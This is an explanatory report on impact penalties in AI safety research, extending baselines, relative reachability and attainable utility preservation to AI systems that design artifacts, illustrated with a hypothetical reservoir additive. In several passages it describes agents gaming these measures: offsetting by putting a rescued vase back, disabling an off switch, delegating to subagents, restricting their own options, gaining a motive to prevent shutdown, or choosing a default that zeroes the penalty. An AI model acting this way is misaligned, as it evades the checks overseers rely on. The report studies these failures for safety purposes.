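# Impact penalties for designed artifacts: baselines, long causal chains and human use

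## What is an impact penalty, and why does a designed artifact escape it?

An impact penalty is a deduction from an AI agent's task score, proportional to how far the world departs from a baseline, the state or course of events used for comparison. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties to stop an agent from changing the world more than its task requires, without specifying in advance which changes are bad. Most of their work concerns agents that act on their surroundings directly, one step after another, like a robot in a room. An AI system can also change the world by producing a design for a substance, device, organism or program that people then make and use. In this report, a designer is an AI system that takes no further action after releasing its design. An artifact is anything that results from the design and keeps having effects after the designer has stopped.

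### The vase nobody mentioned

In the standard example, an agent is rewarded for crossing a room quickly and walks through a vase on the shortest path because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave a version in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in which a robot knocks over a vase of water while carrying a box across a room. They argued that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about all the others. An agent that maximises such a reward may disrupt a great deal for a tiny gain in the task.

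Subtracting points for breaking the vase would address only one of many possible side effects. The robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, as Amodei and colleagues note, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds scratched furniture and collisions with people. Nobody can be confident of having listed them all. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, argue that the list also has to grow as the AI becomes more capable. A ban on killing people has to be extended to imprisoning them or making them unhappy, because a more powerful system has more ways of reaching its goal. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, connect this with the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.

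So researchers turned to penalising change in general. One argument for this is that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a change nobody asked for is more likely to hurt than to help. Another is that side effects are similar across tasks (knocking over furniture is bad for both a painting robot and a cleaning robot), so one solution might serve many tasks. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, hoped that a simple quantity, roughly "impact on everything", could put an upper bound on the complicated quantity "impact on everything people care about". People may also agree more easily on how large an impact is than on whether it is good. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, remark that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful.

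### The general formula

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, including where the agent stands and whether the vase is whole. In each state the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent collects a reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Later rewards count for less because a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is worth about 37 per cent of the same reward now. The agent can also take a do-nothing action, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

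With these pieces Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at time step *t* as

$$r(s_t, a_t) \;-\; \lambda \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where *r* is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. The state that results is $s_{t+1}$, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state for the same moment. The deviation measure *d* is the rule that turns the difference between those two states into a number. The penalty weight λ sets how much a unit of deviation counts against the task. The agent pays this charge at every time step.

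Lindner and colleagues point out that most published proposals fit this form and differ in their baseline, deviation measure and weight. The baseline determines which events count against the agent. It may be the agent's starting state, but is more often the world as it would have gone had the agent done nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still summarises the field in those terms.

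The deviation measure is harder to define. Counting every difference is useless because every action affects everything to some degree. Yudkowsky calculates, for example, that a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. If the measure includes such effects, all plans score as high-impact and the penalty no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest. A cruder measure can fail to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It may well choose a reaction that yields a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that yields a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing λ doesn't fix this, because the AI either leaves the plant idle or risks releasing poison. Designers who penalise change in general therefore still have to specify, at least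 in part, which changes matter.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the role of the weight λ by comparing the vase with an omelette. An agent told to make an omelette has to break eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. A ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase but also forbid the omelette, however much anybody wanted it. A penalty can prevent one and allow the other because it is weighed against the reward. Suppose the short route past the vase saves 2 points and the omelette earns 50, while the broken vase counts as 1 unit of deviation and the broken eggs count as 5. Breaking the vase is then not worthwhile if λ is above 2, and making the omelette is worthwhile if λ is below 10. Between those values, the agent does what its owner would want without having been told anything about vases or eggs.

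This works because the intended change earns much more reward per unit of deviation than the unintended one. If the short route saved 12 points instead of 2, no single λ would both protect the vase and permit the omelette. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) loosely interprets λ as how strongly the reward's designers suspect they got it wrong, which is helpful but doesn't give a value for λ. A common procedure is to start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does useful work. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this unsafe because the agent might do nothing through a million reductions, and the next one might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one.

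In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight, λ, by trial and error. For each penalty in each test environment, they tried eight values between 0.1 and 300, ran 10,000 episodes of training, and kept the value that did best on a performance score hidden from the agent. This is a fair way to compare penalties, but it relies on letting the agent break the vase as many times as needed before λ is set.

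### From low-impact AI to attainable utility

In 2015, Armstrong and Levinstein gave an early general statement of the idea, in which an AI's utility is the value of its goal minus λ times a penalty for impact. They capped the goal's value but not the penalty, so that no gain on the goal could outweigh a catastrophe. They measured impact against a world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. They suggested describing the two worlds with millions or even billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers, reasoning that no AI could seize much power without disturbing some of them. The proposal was conceptual and included no experiments.

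Amodei and colleagues then made side effects one of their five practical research problems in AI safety, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* supplied a small puzzle in which an agent can push a box into a corner from which it cannot be recovered. Krakovna and colleagues addressed that puzzle with relative reachability. This deviation measure is the average loss in the ability to reach each possible state, compared with the baseline, and it penalises breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one. Turner and colleagues followed with attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises any change, up or down, in how well the agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals. To their surprise, the goals did not have to be sensible. In their grid puzzles, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent behave conservatively.

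More recent work on language models that use software tools considers only the agent's own actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) trains small models on tools labeled pure, read, write or destructive. A write is a change that somebody can correct later, while a destructive call cannot be undone. Sending an email is destructive because the recipients have read it. By these definitions, saving a new program to a folder would presumably be a write, since anyone can delete the file, and what the program does once somebody runs it would not affect the label.

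### One act, and then the artifact

A scheme that penalizes an agent step by step is poorly suited to a designer. The literature has little on this case, so the consequences described here are inferences from the published formulas, not demonstrated results.

Suppose that a designer's last action is to hand over a document. The world then differs from the baseline by one document, a deviation close to zero on most measures whatever the document describes, and there is no later step at which to penalize its further effects. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with a small version of this problem. An agent that sets a vase on a moving conveyor belt incurs no penalty if the scoring stops at the current state, because the vase is still whole. Their remedy is the inaction rollout, a prediction of what follows from a given state if the agent does nothing more. The remedy also applies to designers in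 principle, but a designer's single score would depend almost entirely on the forecast, whereas for an agent in a room the forecast supplements a new score at every step.

Some impact penalties would count an artifact's effects. Armstrong and Levinstein compare whole futures, and one of their measures examines a slice of the future perhaps fifty years on, which would include those effects. But an AI penalized for every consequence of its advice can give hardly any useful advice, so they also describe a set-up that leaves the content of the AI's message out of the penalty, and they concede that the message can "still be very dangerous". A short-term penalty misses the artifact's effects because they come too late, while the long-term one may miss them because they come through the message, which was deliberately exempted.

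Amodei and colleagues judged that a system that only makes recommendations to people usually has limited potential for harm, whereas one that directly controls an industrial process can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. That seems right for a speech recogniser, but it holds for a system that designs artifacts only as long as people can correct and oversee the artifact, and several things make that harder than correcting an agent.

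Turner and colleagues built AUP around a repeated process: engineers write a reward, the agent acts on it, and the engineers notice a mistake and write a better one. The penalty is meant to ensure that the agent does not meanwhile destroy what it would need to achieve the corrected reward. Engineers can correct an agent that designs artifacts in the same way, and its next design may be better, but the correction does not change the artifacts already in use. Switching the agent off does not change them either, even though the do-nothing action in the formula stands for being switched off.

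The designer also doesn't control how many artifacts get built. Anyone with the means can follow the design again, in places the designer's forecast never covered. Armstrong and Levinstein worried that a series of low-impact AIs might together have a large impact even if no single one did. Copies of one artifact raise the same worry with only one AI involved, and a penalty based on the forecast for one copy would not account for their combined impact.

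The people who make, sell, install and misuse an artifact determine much of what it does, and they make their decisions after the designer has received its score. Relative reachability and AUP fit this case poorly because both are indexical measures, defined by what one particular agent can do, and the designer has already stopped acting. Naiff and Goel discuss the closest problem in the literature, the subagent, which is a separate system that an agent builds and that then acts on its own. An agent penalized for gaining ability can avoid the penalty by giving the ability to a subagent, since the measure covers only the agent's own states and actions. They add that the agent might instead persuade a human to act for it. An artifact's effects can escape the penalty in the same way, even if the artifact is not an agent and no evasion is intended.

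Finally, artifacts can last a long time. Episodes in Turner and colleagues' experiments ended after at most twenty time steps, whereas a dam, a crop variety or a widely copied piece of code may stay in use for decades, and an organism that reproduces has no set end point.

### The reservoir example

In a hypothetical case, a town draws its water from a reservoir that turns green with algae every summer. The water company asks an AI system to design an additive that will clear the algae. The system returns a recipe with dosing instructions and takes no further part. The company has the additive made, and its staff pour it into the reservoir.

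The recipe could have two versions, both hypothetical. The short-lived additive kills the algae and breaks down after a season, so the company has to buy and add more the next year. The self-renewing additive clears the algae just as well, but it makes more of itself from what it finds in the water and never goes away. If the task score depends only on clear water, the two versions score the same in the first summer. If the score also includes the cost of treatment, the self-renewing version scores higher from the second summer on.

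The fish, the water plants, the river below the dam and the farms that draw from it are the counterparts of the vase, because the request doesn't mention them. The company can reverse its decision to use the short-lived additive by not ordering more, but it can't reverse a decision to use the self-renewing one. Neither can the next town, if an angler's boat carries some of the water there. Whether more people swim in the reservoir or build houses beside it once the water is clear depends on their own choices. On the day of the hand-over, however, both recipes are documents of a page or two and the reservoir is as green as before, so a penalty based only on that day's state is almost zero for either design.

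## What should a world containing the artifact be compared with?

The choice of baseline can decide whether an impact penalty counts against an artifact or in its favor. Researchers have studied three baselines for agents that act step by step, and each has a known fault.

### Baselines for an agent that keeps acting

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works well when only the agent changes the world. To show what happens otherwise, Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and the route that takes the sushi off the belt is the same length as the route that leaves it alone. Once the customer has eaten, the starting state cannot be restored, so an agent penalised for departures from it takes the sushi off the belt before the customer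 can eat. Stopping changes that the agent did not cause, in order to stay near the baseline, is called interference. On a scale from 0 (the undesired behaviour) to 1 (the desired one), agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the agent done nothing from the start. It removes the incentive to interfere, because the customer eats the sushi in both worlds, but it can encourage offsetting, which means undoing an effect to return to the baseline, even when the effect was the point of the task. In a second grid world, a vase rides towards the end of the belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after the rescue the agent is penalised at every step for the vase being intact.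 It can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, having already collected the reward. Agents with discounted relative reachability, which slightly penalises even reversible changes, behaved this way and scored 0. An undiscounted version that counted only losses avoided the problem, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible and so wasn't penalised.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had replaced only its latest action with doing nothing. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward. After that, the baseline also includes the rescued vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. Every deviation measure that Krakovna and colleagues tried worked well with this baseline in the vase world.

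Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a driverless car on a winding road, which crashes if it does nothing for a moment. The stepwise baseline then always includes a crash, so the car is not penalized for spilling a passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that the baseline in which the AI does nothing from the start has the same weakness if the AI takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. Following the road would be a better default, but somebody has to work out such a default for each task, and Lindner and colleagues regard this as an open problem wherever a task needs continuous control.

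The stepwise baseline also gives an agent no reason to correct a mistake it has already set in motion. Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), gives an example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car speeds up on a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, it will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so the collision adds no further penalty and braking counts as the deviation. If impact were measured from the start of the journey, the agent would have a reason to brake. Some offsetting is therefore desirable, just as an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again.

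### When the designer acts only once

The published definitions imply that, for a designer that issues its design at step 0 and then does nothing, the stepwise and inaction baselines compare the same two futures, although nobody seems to have stated this for this case. The stepwise baseline for issuing the design is the future in which the designer does nothing at step 0 and stays idle afterwards (the inaction rollout). This is also the inaction baseline, which is defined as the designer doing nothing from the start. At every later step the designer's actual action is already to do nothing, so the stepwise penalty for those steps is zero and the whole penalty falls at the hand-over.

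For the simplest deviation measure the totals agree as well. Write $s_k$ for the actual state at step *k* and $s^{(0)}_k$ for the state at the same moment had the designer done nothing. Let $R(x; y)$, a number between 0 and 1, stand for how readily an agent could get from state *x* to state *y*. Krakovna and colleagues' stepwise formula for the difficulty of getting back to the baseline then becomes

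$$d_{\text{stepwise}} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,\bigl[\,1-R(s_{k+1};\, s^{(0)}_{k+1})\,\bigr]$$

The sum is the designer's total penalty under the inaction baseline when a penalty is applied at every step. The factor 1 − γ is a constant, so the penalty weight λ can absorb it. Relative reachability and AUP still compare the same two futures, but the arithmetic differs because the stepwise formula averages over the whole future before taking the difference. If an artifact lowered some ability for ten years and raised it by as much for the next ten, its penalty could be near zero under the stepwise formula but well above zero when applied at every step.

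The designer loses the protection against offsetting. An agent in a room incurs a penalty for each change when it makes it, and undoing the change later does not reduce that penalty. A design includes the artifact's later behaviour, so the designer chooses the change and its reversal in one action, and the penalty covers both together. An additive that cleared the reservoir for one summer and then fed the algae back to their old level would have a lower penalty than one that left the water clear.

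Naiff and Goel reach a similar result for agents. They note that if an agent chooses a whole policy for the next τ steps instead of one action, its baseline is equivalent to an inaction baseline of length τ. The penalty then doesn't prevent offsetting within those steps or delayed effects after them. They think this may be a tolerable compromise, since undoing effects in the short term is often welcome. Vika also mentions a single penalty at the start, which compares the agent's whole plan with inaction. She treats it as a technical convenience that avoids tracking how many steps have passed, but it is the only kind of penalty available to a designer.

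Her remedy for offsetting is to go back to the inaction baseline and change the task reward so that the agent earns reward in every state where the task remains done. In the reservoir example, the designer would earn points for each year of clear water, so it would have no reason to bring the algae back. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward gives an agent a motive to prevent its own shutdown, because the agent keeps earning reward after it finishes the job. A designer has already stopped acting by then, but its score keeps growing for as long as the artifact works. This favours the self-renewing additive over the short-lived one and, more generally, artifacts that are hard to remove.

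### Preferences that change over time

An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later. In the discussion under Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong, Levinstein's co-author on *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, said the stepwise penalty was inconsistent in this way. A few days later, in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), he asked whether the cause was the baseline, which resets at every step, or the deviation measure, and concluded that it was the measure. AUP measures how well the agent could achieve each auxiliary goal if it tried, so the penalty contains an optimisation over the agent's own possible actions. He found that a penalty without such an optimisation is "kinda time-consistent".

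The problem can arise for a robot whose one auxiliary goal is pressing a red button. Its path to its real target runs close to the button, and it is penalized for coming close because it could then press the button sooner. If it can first lock its own wheels against turning towards the button for a while, passing the button no longer changes what it could do, and most of the penalty disappears. The robot never intended to press the button, and it gives up the option only to avoid being penalized for having it.

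The problem does not arise in this form for a single act, because a designer that never acts again has no later choices to restrict. But most AI systems that design things will take more than one request. Suppose a design issued in spring proves harmful and the water company asks the same AI for a correction in autumn. By then the stepwise baseline contains the faulty additive, just as the moving car's baseline contained the collision. A measure that counts every change penalizes the correction. A measure that counts only losses does not penalize it, but gives it no reward beyond its task score. An AI that added up all these penalties in advance would be consistent in Armstrong's sense, because it would foresee the autumn penalty in spring, but it would still have a poor incentive to repair its own mistakes.

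### Candidate baselines for an artifact

So the two inaction baselines are the same for a single design but differ for a series of designs. One is a world in which the AI was never switched on, and the other is a world without this particular design. An artifact's impact could also be measured against at least four other baselines, each of which leaves a different class of effects out of the penalty.

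Using the reservoir's present state as the baseline penalises the designer for droughts, new housing and everything else that would have happened anyway, and rewards designs that keep the reservoir unchanged. It also misses the harm of preventing an improvement. If new limits on fertiliser would have brought the fish back within five years, an additive that keeps them away leaves the reservoir as it is today and so receives no penalty.

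Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the AI was never switched on. That world lacks the AI's earlier designs and any changes caused by its mere presence, such as the company's decision to let its own water engineer go. An AI on its fortieth design could therefore reduce its penalty by undoing the previous thirty-nine. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm, because other people have made decisions that depend on those changes.

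If the baseline is the world in which this design is not issued, the penalty ignores everything already under way, including the results of the AI's own earlier work. Suppose each of five successive versions of an additive does one unit more harm than the version before, and the company accepts any design that adds less than two. All five pass, and the town ends up five units worse off. This baseline also has the same fault as in the wrecked car example, because an additive that kills the fish receives no penalty for their deaths if the untreated algae would have killed them anyway.

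The baseline can be a world containing *an ordinary designer's answer*, the artifact a competent engineer would have recommended. Alexander Turner, AUP's first author, suggested something similar for agents in the discussion under Vika's post. He proposed training a "dumber" policy and using its behaviour as the default. That deals with the winding road, because a mediocre driver still follows it. But this baseline doesn't penalize anything customary. If engineers customarily prescribe an algaecide that builds up in the mud, the AI may do so too. There is also no ordinary answer for a kind of artifact that no one has made before, such as an additive that renews itself.

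*The product it replaces.* All harm up to the level of the old product drops out.

If the baseline is a world where a rival builds the same thing later, the penalty covers only the time before the rival would have built it. In a crowded field that could be a few months. If two AI developers each measure their design against the other's expected release, neither is penalized for most of the harm from a product that both were racing to make.

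The predecessor and the rival are forecasts of what the world would contain if the AI did not issue its design. If the town would have gone on buying the old additive, that world contains the old additive. The ordinary designer's answer is different, because somebody has to decide what counts as ordinary. When a reader asked whether a baseline should reflect what ought to happen, Vika replied that it should represent what happens by default, to filter out effects the agent did not cause. On that view, the ordinary designer's answer is a standard of conduct rather than a baseline, though it may still be useful to score a design against it.

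### Minus four or plus six

In this invented example, the old product does 10 units of harm a year, the new one does 6, and a world with neither has none. An ordinary designer's product would do 5, and a rival would launch an identical copy of the new product after three years. The table gives the new product's penalty for several comparison worlds, with no discounting.

| Comparison world | Its yearly harm | Yearly penalty | Ten-year total |
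|---|---|---|---|
| Neither product | 0 | +6 | +60 |
| Old product stays in use | 10 | −4 | −40 |
| Ordinary designer's product | 5 | +1 | +10 |
| Neither for three years, then the rival's copy | 0, then 6 | +6, then 0 | +18 |
| Old product for three years, then the rival's copy | 10, then 6 | −4, then 0 | −12 |

The new product is the same in every row. Some of the disagreement is about facts and can be included in the forecast. Suppose the town would otherwise have kept the old product with probability *p* and used nothing with probability 1 − *p*. The expected yearly penalty is then 6 − 10*p*. This is zero at *p* = 0.6, so two honest forecasters who put *p* at 0.5 and 0.7 would disagree about whether the design should get a penalty or a credit.

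The −4 is also correct only if every unit of the new product replaces a unit of the old. If the new one is cheaper and twice as many towns buy it, its harm rises to 12 and the −4 becomes +2. Fuel regulators have faced the same question.

Most impact penalties can't be negative. Relative reachability counts losses and ignores gains, so a measure of harm built the same way would give the new product a penalty of 0, and would also give 0 to a replacement that did 9.9 units of harm or 1. AUP counts changes in both directions, so a measure built that way would give the new product a penalty of 4 for being less harmful than the old one, and the design with the lowest penalty would be one exactly as harmful as its predecessor. Allowing a penalty of −4 fixes both problems, but it lets the designer add up to 4 units of some other harm without the total penalty rising above 0. It therefore seems sensible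 to calculate the penalty against the old product and against no product, and to report both, since a design that does badly on both is bad whichever baseline is right.

### Definitions of harm need a default too

Philosophers run into the same difficulty when they define harm. On the most widely accepted definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula for AI systems. They compare the utility $U_a$ that a person gets from the AI's action *a* with the utility $U_{\bar a}$ that the same person would have got from a default action *ā*, and count only the shortfall:

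$$h = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\{0,\; U_{\bar a} - U_a\}\bigr]$$

A harm-averse system then maximises utility minus λ*h*. This has the same form as an impact penalty, but it penalises only changes that make somebody worse off.

Applied person by person, the formula can show harm that doesn't appear in a total. Suppose the old additive's 10 units fell on anglers and the new one's 6 fall on farmers downstream. The total has dropped by 4, but with the old additive as the default, the anglers gain 10 and the farmers lose 6, so the harm is 6. A designer that maximised utility minus λ*h* would prefer the old additive whenever λ was above two-thirds. Adding harms across people goes beyond the single-person formula, and Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, warn that a plain sum can mislead because it doesn't distinguish a policy that harms 1,000 people at random from one that harms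 1,000 members of the same poor minority.

The two groups disagree about what the default should be. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Four patients in five survive with either treatment. If the default is no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody, and the second harms the 10 per cent of patients whom it kills and who would have recovered on their own. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with all the alternatives at once, and conclude that the first harms 16 per cent of patients and the second 20 per cent. The figure for the first is 16 per cent because one patient in five dies after it, and the second would have saved four-fifths of those.

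*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares outcomes with a default level of utility, which need not be the utility that any action would produce. An act harms a person if it causes her to end up below this level when an alternative would have brought a better outcome. The level depends on what she can reasonably expect. A diner who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who counts on tips, but not a waiter in a European country where nobody expects one, although the causes and effects are the same.

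Beckers and colleagues object to default actions with the case of a doctor who prescribes the recommended medicine to a patient with a rare allergy. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor has done no harm, however ill the patient becomes. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and does not imply moral approval, so the medicine's effect should be judged by comparison with no medicine. They give a counterexample in which a thief takes money from Bob and a kind colleague replaces it. Bob ends up at his default level, so the theft counts as harmless unless the default is higher than anything he ever had.

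Both cases can also arise with artifacts. A water additive that follows standard industry practice but kills the fish counts as harmful if the baseline is no product, but not if the baseline is what an ordinary designer would have proposed. If the water company then restocks the fish every spring, a penalty based on the difference between the fish population and a fixed level will be zero for as long as somebody pays for the restocking.

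Neither group offers a general method for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave it to whoever asks the question, and Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that people who disagree about harm can trace the disagreement to different defaults. Leaving the choice open is reasonable when people are judging a finished product, but when an AI optimises a penalty, somebody has to fix the default before the work begins. An AI that could choose its own default could choose one that made its penalty zero.

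The two accounts largely agree on rivals. Richens and colleagues describe Alice, who steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Under a simple comparison, Alice does no harm, because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. They therefore keep Eve's behavior fixed at what she actually did, which was nothing, so Alice's theft counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues get the same result for Batman, who dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him. For an artifact, this means that if a rival didn't build the product because the AI's version came first, the comparison assumes the rival would never have built it. In the table's fourth row, the new product's ten-year penalty would then be 60 instead of 18.

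An exception applies when the artifact is meant to prevent something worse. Richens and colleagues compare two cases with the same causal structure. In one, a thief takes one dollar from Bob before a better thief can take two. In the other, a markswoman shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, but some philosophers argue that the markswoman did not harm the captive, because she shot him to prevent something worse. A company might likewise commission a mild product to keep a dangerous one off the market. Comparing the product with its rival is then part of the task, and the company should say so in advance. Otherwise, anyone designing a product in a competitive field could use the same excuse.

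The result also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues describe a driverless car that swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, also called Bob, because hitting the stationary car ahead would have injured him more. The manufacturer had allowed for only two actions, swerving or doing nothing, and swerving was the better of the two. Bob says the car could also have alerted him, and he would have steered around the obstacle. A baseline of "this design not issued" likewise gives a designer only two options, issuing the design or not. If the AI could have designed the short-lived additive just as easily, the self-renewing one should be compared with it as well as with a reservoir full of algae.

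## Does the artifact leave people able to go back?

Once the baseline is fixed, we still need a way to measure how the artifact's world differs from it. At the end of the first summer, the reservoir is clear with either additive, so a measure based only on how clear the water is gives both the same penalty, even though the town can reverse its choice only with the short-lived one. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, quantifies this kind of difference.

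### Reachability, term by term

The measure starts from how easily an agent can get from one state, *x*, to another, *y*:

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\bigr]$$

Here π is a policy and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps it takes from *x* to *y*. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ is at most 1, and values below 1 make distant states count as less reachable. It is separate from γ, which discounts rewards. 𝔼 is the average over chance outcomes, and the maximum is taken over policies, so *R* uses the policy that best reaches *y*. With $\gamma_r$ = 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state ten steps away has 0.35, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. With $\gamma_r$ = 1, delay doesn't matter, and *R* is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching *y*.

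The simplest penalty built on this is unreachability, $1-R(s_t;\,s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting from the actual state back to the baseline state. It can't exceed 1, and any irreversible act brings it to 1, so breaking one vase incurs the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Once an agent has to do something irreversible, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid further damage.

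Relative reachability replaces the single question of getting back with a question about every state:

$$\text{average loss}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{z}\max\bigl\{0,\;R(s';z)-R(s;z)\bigr\}$$

Here *s* is the actual state, *s′* is the baseline state, and *z* runs through all *M* possible states. The difference in the bracket is how much harder *z* is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline. Taking the maximum with zero discards the gains, and dividing the sum by *M* averages the losses over all states.

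Breaking a hundred vases now carries a larger penalty than breaking one, though the difference is less than one might expect. Suppose that a state records only which vases in a room are whole, so *n* vases give 2ⁿ states. Breaking *k* of them makes every state in which any of those *k* is whole unreachable, and the penalty is the share of states lost, $1-2^{-k}$. The first vase adds 0.5 and the second 0.25. After ten the total is 0.999, so the other ninety add almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues don't work this out, but it follows from the formula. If the penalty instead counts separate facts ("vase 37 is whole", "vase 37 is broken"), every broken vase adds the same amount. With a hundred vases and two hundred facts, that amount is 1/200.

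### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues compared the two measures on the box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal, loses 1 for every step, and has to move a box out of its way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. Even on the longer route, the exact starting state can no longer be reached, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Agents with the unreachability penalty therefore took the short route with all three baselines and scored 0, the same as agents with no penalty. Agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

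Unreachability did better in the sushi world described earlier, but only because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did. The penalty therefore stayed at 1 and gave the agent no reason to take the customer's food. In another world, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode early. With the inaction baseline, relative-reachability agents disabled the switch if they counted only losses of reachability, but not if they also counted gains.

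In these experiments the program computed reachability between all pairs of states and used a perfect simulator for the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues presented the worlds as a proof of concept and acknowledged that the exact measure is intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. They suggested computing it over a set of representative states instead.

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave a reason why lost options matter at all: somebody may want to do something else in the same place afterwards. A person with a broken vase can't put flowers in it. Their agent earns a bonus for how well it could carry out an unknown next task, drawn at random from all possible goal states. To stop the agent from guarding the sushi for the sake of some future sushi task, they run a second, imaginary agent from the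 baseline state. The bonus for goal *i* is

$$V_i(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\bigr]$$

where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps from the actual state to the goal and $N_i(s')$ is the number from the baseline state. The slower of the two sets the bonus, so the agent gains nothing from keeping a goal within reach that the baseline would have put out of reach. In a world without chance this produces the same incentives as relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that it then gives no incentive to interfere.

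They compared it with a simple bonus for being able to return to the start. The table gives the average number of undesired acts per episode, counting interference in the sushi world and side effects in the others.

| Bonus added to the task reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
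| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The bonus for returning to the start stopped working when the task required an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin that then disappears. The future-tasks bonus still worked, but the exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. The neural network could handle that puzzle but still left about one box stuck per episode. Nobody could enumerate the states of a real reservoir, so anyone applying the measure to an artifact will have to choose a short list of states.

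### Reachable by whom?

In all of these experiments, the penalty measures only the abilities of the agent that acts. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) points out this restriction, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes the same point about both AUP and relative reachability. The restriction matters little when a robot shares a room with its owner, because a vase that the robot can't mend is usually one that the owner can't mend either. It matters more when the agent designs an artifact for other people, because the formula then measures the designer's abilities rather than those of the people who use the artifact.

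The argument is an inference from the published definition. After the hand-over the designer does nothing, so it has exactly one policy left, and a maximum over one policy is no maximum at all. The definition shrinks to

$$R_{\text{designer}}(x;y)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma_r^{\,N_0(x;y)}\bigr]$$

where $N_0(x;y)$ is the number of steps until the world arrives at *y* without the designer, with everyone else behaving as forecast. If $\gamma_r$ = 1, this is the probability that the world ever passes through *y*. Relative reachability then becomes the average drop in the probability that each state will occur. That compares two forecasts of what happens, and nobody's ability to do anything enters into it.

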